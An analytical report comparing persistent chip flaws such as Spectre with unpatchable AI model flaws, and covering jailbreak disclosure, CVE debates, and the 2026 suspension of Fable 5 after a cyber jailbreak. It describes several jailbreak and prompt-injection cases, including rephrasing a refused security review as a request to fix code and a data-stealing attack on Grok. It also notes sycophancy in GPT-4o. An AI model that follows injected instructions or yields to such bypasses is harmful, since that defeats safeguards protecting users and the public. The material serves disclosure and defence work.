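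In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) call Spectre a fundamental design flaw and not a processor bug, because the processor still gives the right answer to every calculation. They worked at Google on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' JavaScript, where they added several defences and measured how much each slowed a standard set of JavaScript tests.

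| Defence | Approximate running time (unprotected = 1) |
|---|---|
| Make the processor wait at every branch instead of guessing | 2.8 |
| Avoid jumps whose destination the processor would guess | 1.5 |
| Neutralise memory reads that follow a wrong guess | 1.2 |
| Force out-of-range positions in a list to a safe value | 1.1 |

None of these defences was comprehensive. *Triosecuris* (2026) explains that researchers classify Spectre attacks by the prediction mechanism they exploit, and that a defence against one type may do nothing against another. Mcilroy and colleagues wrote that one type, which exploits guesses about whether two memory operations use the same address, "defeats everything we could think of". The defences were also easy to remove by accident, because their extra steps have no effect on a program's results in normal operation. An engineer trying to make V8 faster removed some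 of them this way.

Chrome shipped some of these defences, then switched to running code from different websites in separate processes, relying on the hardware to keep their memory apart. Malicious code may still be able to read everything in its own process, but that process should no longer contain other websites' secrets.

Researchers keep finding new forms of Spectre. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (January 2025) introduced a class of attacks that exploit wrong guesses in a processor's microcode. Intel doesn't publish its microcode, so outsiders can't be sure how many similar flaws remain.

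In August 2026 researchers showed that all the major types of Spectre also work on commercial processors that use a different architecture, RISC-V. On one chip they read protected memory at 338 bytes per second, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). At that speed, an attacker could copy a 32-byte encryption key in a tenth of a second if they knew where it was stored, but searching a gigabyte of memory for it could take 34 days. Software defences written for other processors do not transfer directly to these chips.

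The same month, Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, described a way around recent defences on Intel and AMD processors. These defences clear or isolate the processor's record of past decisions before sensitive code relies on it. Trujillo and Yan found that an attacker can influence the record again between this step and the processor's next guess. According to MIT News, this gap is sometimes only a handful of instructions long.

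The Hacker News (2026) reported that Trujillo and Yan had told AMD and Intel in February, and that AMD engineers wrote a fix for the Linux operating system dated 2 June. Intel (2026) said its existing guidance covered the behaviour and that it had not observed a real-world, end-to-end attack on its processors. Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that in September a further attack, Branch Target Reuse, affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

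### What chips and models have in common

Spectre closely resembles prompt injection because both exploit a useful feature. A processor runs faster by executing instructions before confirming that they are needed, and an assistant is useful because it follows instructions it finds in text. Engineers don't want to give up either ability, so they use partial defences and measure the side effects. Chrome's defences mainly slowed the browser. A model's defences often make it refuse requests, which can be worse for the user than a slower browser that still finishes the job.

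Chrome's engineers first tried to prevent the leak inside V8, then assumed it could happen and limited what it could expose. CaMeL takes a similar approach to prompt injection by limiting what a deceived assistant can do. Chrome's experience is a good reason to plan such limits from the start, because its engineers concluded that securing everything inside the browser would have required a compiler overhaul, a full audit and new defences for millions of lines of code.

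The same classes of flaws recur across chips and across models, partly because designers in each field use similar methods. RISC-V processors use a different instruction set from Intel's, but those that also guess which instructions come next and run them early can have the same weakness, known as Spectre. AI companies train their models in similar ways, and the same kinds of jailbreak keep recurring. Removing the underlying weakness may require a new generation of redesigned chips or newly pretrained models. Until then, operating systems and browsers limit the damage Spectre can do, while safety classifiers and access restrictions limit the harm from flaws in models.

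### Where the comparison fails

Engineers understand these hardware flaws much better than most model flaws. Tim Coe, who had designed division circuits, worked out which of the Pentium's table entries were faulty by studying the chip's wrong answers. No one can work back from a chatbot's bad answers to a short list of faulty weights. The gap is smaller for Spectre, because researchers know how it works in general but can't inspect every part of a commercial chip that might leak information.

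Chip designers can also write precise rules for what a processor must keep secret. Kocher and colleagues called for such rules in the specifications that programmers rely on. With a precise rule, researchers can prove that a defence works, at least for a simplified model of the processor. Mcilroy and colleagues did this for one defence. No comparable rule separates every harmful request to a trained model from every harmless one.

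A hardware flaw also comes with a list of affected parts. MITRE's *CVE-2019-8900* (2025) lists the chips vulnerable to checkm8 as Apple's A5 to A11, so owners can check whether their phone has one. An open-weight model may have thousands of altered copies, many without a clear record of their origin. A new boot ROM can also remove a particular mistake for certain, as Apple's later chips did with checkm8, while a retrained model that passes thousands of jailbreak tests may still fail the next one.

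Fixes are easier to deliver to hosted models than to hardware. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day, while Intel had to manufacture and distribute new processors. But a corrected Pentium could replace the old one without changing the results that were already right, whereas correcting a model usually changes some of them, so customers have to test it again.

Attacks on hardware are also often harder to carry out than jailbreaks. Checkm8 requires physical access to the phone, and Kocher and colleagues saw Spectre as a risk mainly where an attacker can run code on the victim's processor. A jailbreak may need only text that anyone can copy. The industry has lived with Spectre for nearly nine years, but that is weak evidence that people can safely live with equally persistent flaws in models that could help someone build a weapon.

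### Which case fits which model flaw

| Model flaw | Closest hardware case | What the hardware case suggests | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit with no useful purpose, such as always opening with "Certainly" | Pentium division bug | Replace the faulty version for everyone | Replacing a hosted model is quick, but other answers may change |
| Prompt injection, recurring jailbreaks and help with hacking | Spectre | Accept partial defences and limit what a failure can reach | Nobody can define the flaw as precisely |
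| Dangerous abilities in open-weight copies | Checkm8 and the Switch flaw | Offer a better replacement and control access to connected services | Anyone can copy the files, and they don't wear out |

The comparison with checkm8 is too optimistic for open-weight models. People eventually replace vulnerable phones because the battery fails, they want a better camera, or Apple stops updating them. An old model file still works on a new computer, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular long after a safer version came out. Checkm8 also requires physical access to each device, whereas one person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone.

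Sycophancy resembles more than one of these cases. When an update suddenly makes it worse, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, the developer can withdraw the faulty version, much as Intel withdrew the flawed Pentium. The milder sycophancy that remained after the rollback is more like Spectre, because it is hard to separate from politeness. Many GPT-4o users were angry when OpenAI replaced their model, whereas Pentium owners wanted new chips and were angry when Intel refused to replace them.

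## Disclosing a flaw that has no patch

Someone who finds a lasting flaw in a chip or a model has to decide whom to tell and when. The standard procedure in software security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor and both keep quiet until a patch is ready or a deadline passes. This embargo protects users because attackers can exploit a published vulnerability at once, while most users can do little until they have the patch. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying the patch, so releasing it usually ends the embargo.

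### What an embargo achieves without a patch

When a flaw won't be patched, an embargo only delays when attackers learn of it. If there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker finds the flaw independently, the chance that one has found it is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. The embargo has mostly served its purpose if the developer adds a good filter in the third month. But if the developer changes nothing, users are no safer after a year, and in the meantime they didn't know to take precautions such as stopping their assistant from reading strangers' emails.

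An embargo on a model flaw therefore needs a deadline that doesn't depend on a repair. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher warned of a data-stealing attack on Grok in June, and that Grok was still leaking data when the news broke in August. Publication helped attackers, but it also let users learn of the danger, and two months of private notice had not stopped the leak.

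A developer can also repair a hosted model without anyone outside noticing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that users of hosted models often can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair. A software patch leaves a public trace even if the maintainers write no advisory, but the developer's notice may be the only record customers get of a repair to a hosted model.

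Embargoes are even harder when a flaw affects several companies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs in one vendor's product. 0DIN (2026), a network that Mozilla founded to reward people who find flaws in AI models, lists 12 affected models from six companies in one jailbreak notice. According to the notice, the flaw was disclosed on 18 December 2025 and published on 10 July 2026, nearly seven months later.

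If each of six companies has an independent 80% chance of blocking a jailbreak by the deadline, the chance that all six will be ready is only about 26%. Waiting for the slowest company keeps every company's customers uninformed, while publishing at the deadline exposes the customers of any company that is late. Several of the models in 0DIN's notice are open-weight, so some downloaded copies will stay vulnerable however long the embargo lasts.

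### Four ways to disclose

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish everything, publicly describe the class of jailbreak without the working prompt, share the details privately with developers, or withhold them.

Full publication puts the most pressure on a developer and lets anyone check that the flaw is real. It also gives a working method to attackers, some of whom are looking for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

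In June 2026 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after the model's release. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had said it tested the model extensively to make sure nobody could easily jailbreak it. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* treats Pliny's jailbreak as the immediate cause of the US government directive that took Fable 5 offline, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the shutdown to an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks.

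0DIN had also tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Anthropic models. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the suspension cut the last test short. Overall resistance to jailbreaks had therefore improved a great deal, which the most famous jailbreak alone did not show.

Publishing only the class of a flaw lets developers know what to test for and helps customers judge whether they are exposed. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, does this in entry AVID-2026-R0067, which describes in general terms the disguise used in a jailbreak that affected several models. It is hard to decide how much detail is safe, because an attacker could have a language model fill in what a vague description leaves out, much as Peng and colleagues had one write variants of known jailbreaks.

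Private sharing gets the details to people who can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to disclose how much the companies use the agreement. Details shared this way don't reach developers outside the forum or the many people who run their own copies of open-weight models.

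Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from attackers, but also from the developers who might block it. Social-media digests in July 2026 carried a claim that Pliny had another universal jailbreak and was withholding it because it would be hard to patch. These digests are weak evidence, and customers cannot act on a claim without a success rate or a list of affected models. A researcher in this position could at least publish a hash of the prompt. If the prompt later became public, the hash would prove that the researcher had it by the date the hash was published, though not that it had worked.

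The best way to disclose a flaw that has no patch depends on who could use the information. Sycophancy and confident falsehoods usually involve no attacker, so a finder can publish full examples immediately. Operators can protect themselves against prompt injection by cutting off the model's access to tools, which is a reason to publish the class of attack and the mitigation early, even before the developer has finished its own work. Potential victims of a weapons jailbreak can't protect themselves by reading about it, so the finder should privately tell every affected developer and the relevant government agencies, and publish later without the prompt.

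### The dispute over CVE numbers

Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should not normally get CVE numbers, which are used to catalogue software vulnerabilities. Under the CVE rules, a vulnerability must break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nvidia proposes also asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks such a guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and correct it.

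Nvidia answers no to both in almost every case. It reasons that a jailbroken model is still applying its weights as trained, and that any model people can query freely is open to the same families of attack, so assigning a number would add nothing beyond the fact that models are vulnerable. Nvidia places the fault in the application that failed to control access or catch the hostile request. It compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the database runs the query as designed and the mistake is in the website that let the query through.

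The comparison with SQL injection does not extend to the repair, because the builder of an AI application has no equivalent of the parameterised query. Nvidia's answer to its second question is also too sweeping. All models may be open to jailbreaks, but the fall from 130 working jailbreaks to 11 across three Anthropic models shows that particular jailbreaks work on some versions and not others. Customers could use that information when choosing a version.

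Nvidia makes one exception, for models that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. A poisoned weights file is a distinct object with reproducible bad behaviour, so assigning it a CVE number can help people avoid it. Even then, Nvidia thinks that checking where data and weights came from will often work better than issuing a CVE.

CVE numbers have been assigned inconsistently to flaws in trained models. Cattell and colleagues describe a flaw that allowed outsiders to build a copy of an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. That flaw received a CVE number, and the mitigation was to limit the information the filter gave out. CERT published a vulnerability note about a way around Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received no CVE number.

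Cattell and colleagues favour a separate list for models, Common Flaws and Exposures, which could also cover flaws such as bias that don't fit the definition of a security vulnerability. They give the example of a model that an auditor has certified as unbiased but that later proves biased against a group nobody tested. Once the bias is disclosed, people in that group can change how they use the model and the auditor can widen the next audit, without waiting for a repair.

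A list separate from CVE seems the better solution for model flaws. Companies use tools that draw on CVE entries to decide what to patch, and entries with no patch would fill those tools with alerts that nobody can clear. Nvidia objects mainly to recording model flaws in CVE, and its objections don't show that a public record is unnecessary. AVID already assigns its own identifiers to these flaws.

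### What developers would promise instead of a patch

Cattell and colleagues propose a scheme called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which a developer first publishes what its model is for and where its limits are. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that description. A developer could try to avoid reports by describing its model very narrowly, but the scheme also covers common uses the developer did not foresee. An automated process helps reproduce each report, and an independent panel mediates disputes.

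The panel matters because models are expected to make some mistakes. An easy, repeatable way around a spam filter is worth reporting, but one junk email that gets through is not. In less clear cases, a developer might reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check, or a reporter might present a few ordinary errors as proof of bias. The developer therefore promises to let others judge the model against its published description, instead of promising a patch.

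*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving researchers who report flaws a standard form, rules of conduct, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Researchers need this protection because testing a model for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use.

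*From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by the AI Security Institute (AISI) with the NCSC, adapts software disclosure to attacks that get around a model's safeguards. Professional Security reports that it sets out principles for "safeguard bypass" bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. Under these principles, developers should define what counts as a successful bypass, deal with known weaknesses before opening the programme, and give each report a unique identifier so staff can track and reproduce it.

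These promises cover how reports are handled. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* notes that the two agencies left open how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will run. The agencies also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a reporting programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

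Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and want an independent clearinghouse. It would grade every report against one standard, notify all affected developers and governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish, and the clearinghouse would release statistics on how long each developer took to respond. This would address the problem of one company keeping secret a flaw that others share. FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026 by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities, is an early version of part of this system. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process and depends on developers choosing to respond.

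### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

The rules vary even within one company. The table compares three of Anthropic's channels. The first row is based on Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026, and the other two are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| Channel | Who can report | When the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in code and infrastructure | Anyone who follows the rules | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
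| Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 | Anyone, without payment | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

The bug bounty policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for them. It promises to acknowledge reports of code vulnerabilities within three working days and to remedy them "to the extent feasible". Researchers who use the code or cyber channels are free to report similar problems to other companies. The weapons agreement is less clear about this, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be able to tell only one of those companies.

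OpenAI also runs a weapons bounty under a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer and finding. It is reasonable to keep working prompts secret when they concern weapons, but much harder to justify permanently hiding that a flaw exists, because the public then can't learn how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a fixed period has passed.

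An earlier Anthropic bounty avoided much of this conflict. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had not yet deployed. No customer relied on those classifiers, so nobody needed a warning about weaknesses that were kept private.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says that correcting jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method or track a report. They argue that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Repairing the model is slow, but that is no reason to refuse a report that could help developers add a filter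 quickly.

Some reports get no useful reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. One possible reason is that acknowledging a report would create a record of the danger, which people could later use to sue the company for negligence.

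### What a notice should contain

A software advisory can be short because its main instruction is to install the new version. A notice about an unpatched model flaw has to help readers decide whether and how to keep using the model. The example below uses invented figures for an email assistant that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | The 3 March version, in the app and the API; the developer has not tested customers' fine-tuned copies |
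| Behaviour | The assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in incoming email |
| Failure rate | 12 of 3,000 test emails (0.4%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 0.7%) |
| Mitigation | A filter added on 9 May; no failures in 3,000 new test emails |
| Cost of the mitigation | The filter also blocks 0.3% of harmless emails |
| Remaining risk | Up to about 0.1% of similar emails may still succeed, and attackers who adapt to the filter may do better |
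| Advice to operators | Require a person's approval before the assistant sends anything |
| Next update | 9 August, or sooner if the filter fails |

The disclosure should include dates because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. The number of tests matters as much as the failure rate. The developer should also call the filter a mitigation, because a customer who reads "fixed" may reasonably restore the assistant's permission to send email.

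For a weapons jailbreak, the public version of the notice should leave out the prompt and perhaps the failure rate for each model, since attackers could use those rates to choose which model to try first. Developers and government testers can receive those details privately. The notice should stay open as long as the flaw exists, with a new failure rate added whenever the developer changes the model or the filter.

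## Deciding when an incident is fixed

If a notice about a model stays open as long as the flaw exists, many notices will never close. Customers and regulators still need to know when an incident is over, but they may disagree about what counts as over. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how the company should respond to one jailbreak, and the public lost access to a leading model for nearly three weeks.

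### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to prevent people from using the model's exceptional skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the government's request.

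Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

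Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

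The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so it gave Anthropic no test that a repair would have to pass. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the government based the order on its own assessment of the risks. He said the order had not required a review by other departments.

### The dispute over what Anthropic should have done

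David Sacks, a White House adviser, set out the officials' case on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the guardrails between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Dario Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks also said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another senior official who called the controls "a last resort".

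This argument doesn't depend on how much damage the jailbreak had done, because Anthropic had relied on the guardrails to justify a public release, and their failure gave officials a reason to question that release. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks the government was wrong, compares the argument to worrying about an escaped bear even if it has eaten only two flowers so far. Wrongly leaving a model online can also do more lasting harm than wrongly pausing it, because a developer can restore the model after a few days but can't take back hacking help that an attacker has already received. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

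In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never declined to fix anything. Officials told the same outlet that Anthropic had not taken their request seriously enough. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without a record of the calls.

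Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an exploit for one of them, and every other model the company tried could do that too. Anthropic also said it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that leading developers could hardly release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear technical grounds.

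Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, objected to the whole idea of a repair. She had read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, and she explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. The researchers then did further manual work to produce scripts that tested the fixes. Defenders need this kind of help every day, so she argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026).

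Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same help, because each repair reveals where a vulnerability was. A script that checks a repair may also have to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. This could explain why Anthropic describes demonstrating an exploit, while Moussouris describes testing a patch.

The evidence supports Anthropic and Moussouris on what the jailbreak had produced. Moussouris was not a randomly chosen reviewer, but Anthropic's comparison with other models supports the same conclusion. The evidence does less to address the officials' concern about what the jailbreak might produce next, because Amazon's researchers used code with known or planted vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. A stronger model's advantage might appear only on harder code.

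thezvi proposes an experiment that could settle this. Testers would choose real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable hole that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the hole was, some would try to exploit it with the jailbroken Fable 5 and others with the weaker models. If the first group did no better, the jailbreak would have given them no useful advantage on that software. Anthropic's published account gives no result from such a test. thezvi also thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued, as a matter of practical politics.

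CNAS attributes much of the trouble to the lack of a standing process. It recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak, from patching it to requiring verified identities or cutting off public access. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept during an assessment.

### The new classifier

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still occasionally give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

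Anthropic doesn't mention any change to Fable 5's weights, so the model presumably still has the ability that Amazon's researchers used. Repeated attempts may also get past the classifier, as with any block that sometimes fails. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities in Amazon's test code, so switching models protects people only when Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 would miss.

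The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit outweighs the added false positives.

Moussouris saw this as the outcome she had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that the new guardrails send defensive work to a weaker model, and that most organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos. Meanwhile, attackers can use foreign and open-weight models. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, raising a similar concern. He expects US developers to block more legitimate security work to avoid the same treatment, which would make their models much less useful to defenders outside the trusted groups.

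Her first claim, that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, was right about the model's ability but wrong if it meant that Anthropic could not block the reported technique. She was also right that the fix would hinder defensive work. How much depends on how many defensive requests the classifier diverts to Opus 4.8 and how much worse that model's answers are.

The government's conditions for ending the suspension were mostly about Anthropic's conduct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). None of these conditions limits how often jailbreaks may succeed. In mid-June, a source had told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak,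 the solution might be an "attitude fix" (*They screwed us*, 2026). The settlement depended on trust at least as much as on the patch Sacks had asked for.

### Five grades of closure

Officials, Anthropic and Moussouris could have disagreed about whether Fable 5 was "fixed" even if they all used the word correctly. A developer can avoid this kind of disagreement by stating which of five grades of closure a repair has reached.

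| Grade | What it means | Fable 5 after 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported case blocked | The reported technique now seldom works | Met, at over 99% |
| Class made rare | Unseen variants seldom work, even for informed attackers | Not shown |
| Harm bounded | A failure can do only a limited, stated amount of damage | Partly met |
| Cause removed | The model no longer has the tendency or ability behind the flaw | Not met |
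| All copies replaced | Nobody can still use a version without the repair | Met for Fable 5 if every service that offers it uses the new classifier |

The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is not evidence about the wider class. Other evidence suggests that jailbreaking Fable 5 was difficult but possible. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model, so it evidently did not consider the institute's jailbreak universal.

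The damage from the reported technique was already limited before the repair, because other models could do the same work. For more serious jailbreaks, Anthropic relies on monitoring and stores customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks. These measures can shorten an attack, but they don't limit the damage from one that succeeds before anyone notices. Removing the cause would mean removing much of the model's ability to repair code.

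A repair can reach these grades in any order. Cutting an assistant's access to email can limit the harm from prompt injection even if the injections still succeed. Replacing every copy of a model achieves little if the new version blocks only one wording of the prompt that triggers the flaw. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o replaced the faulty update throughout ChatGPT, but the restored model still flattered users.

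Ordinary software rarely reaches all five either. Django's maintainers removed the cause of the map-image flaw from their code, but they can't make everyone stop running old releases. They can still call the flaw fixed for most purposes, because anyone who installs the patch is safe from it. Users of a model may have no version that gives them the same assurance.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

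A mitigation can last for years without anyone showing that the cause is gone. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the service from using the label. In 2018 WIRED tested the service with tens of thousands of animal pictures and found that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing. Google confirmed that it had blocked those terms. In 2023 The New York Times found that Google Photos still couldn't search for gorillas successfully, and Google said the feature's benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

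The block worked because an image-labelling system chooses from a fixed list of labels. If the software never displays one of them, the system can't apply that label to anyone, however badly the underlying model performs. A chatbot has no such list and can express the same insult in countless ways. Google's block therefore reached a higher grade than most filters on language models can. It stopped the reported case and fully bounded the harm from that label.

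The drawback for users was also easy to describe. They could not search for their pictures of gorillas. But the block also kept outsiders from seeing whether the model still made the mistake, so they could not track any progress on the underlying flaw.

Lifting such a block takes very strong evidence. Suppose a new model mislabels a person in one of every 100 million photographs, and the service receives a billion photographs of people a day. Without the block, the service would produce about ten of these insults daily. Google would need to test about 300 million suitable photographs without a single error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than even that. Keeping the block may be sensible for a minor feature, but a developer would find it much harder to accept a permanent block on debugging code.

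### European duties to correct, update and recall

US officials improvised a response to Fable 5 using an export-control power. The European Union has laws that deal more directly with defective products and AI systems, but these laws differ on what a company must do about a flaw.

| Law | Who is responsible | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk AI systems that they have reason to think break the Act's rules | They must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate |
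| AI Act, Article 79 | Operators of systems that a national authority finds risky and in breach of the Act | The authority orders correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission can request compliance or mitigation, or ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | They must address vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates during a support period |
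| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of defective products, including software | They must compensate people for certain kinds of harm, and a missing safety update can make them liable |

The AI Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply of a system, and recall as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can recall a hosted system by switching it off, but can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

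Article 20 covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, so it doesn't automatically apply to a general chatbot. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and Article 20 will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, a system with a known jailbreak will not necessarily violate the Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no general failure rate above which a provider must act.

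The Act could also encourage providers to contain a flaw instead of retraining the model. If a repair substantially changes a high-risk system in ways the provider had not planned for in its original assessment, the system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Adding a filter is less likely to count as a substantial change than retraining the model. Reassessing a retrained model is a sensible precaution, but it delays the repairs most likely to address the cause of a flaw.

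Article 79's limit of 15 working days also favours containment. That is long enough for a rollback or a new classifier, and the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 about 12 working days after imposing them. Repeating post-training and testing the result could take much longer, and a provider that can't finish in time may have to withdraw the system before the work is done.

Article 93 fits general-purpose models best because it treats mitigation as a possible remedy. The Commission can request mitigation after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. If the provider offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lutnick's letter ended the Fable 5 suspension in a similar way. The article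 doesn't specify how well a mitigation must work, so the Commission and the provider would have to agree on tests.

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose duties mostly begin in December 2027, follows software practice more closely. It requires manufacturers to keep security updates separate from functionality updates where technically feasible, so that customers can install a repair without accepting other changes. A developer can do this for the code around a model or for a separate classifier, but usually not when it retrains the model.

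The Act also requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. If susceptibility to prompt injection counted as such a vulnerability, nobody could sell an email assistant, because every model is susceptible. Regulators will probably have to consider the whole product, including limits on what the assistant can do. The Act seems to cover a bank assistant that leaks customer records after an injection, but it does not cover sycophancy, which involves no cyberattack. A chatbot that people use only through a website may also fall outside the Act, which covers remote processing mainly when a product depends on it.

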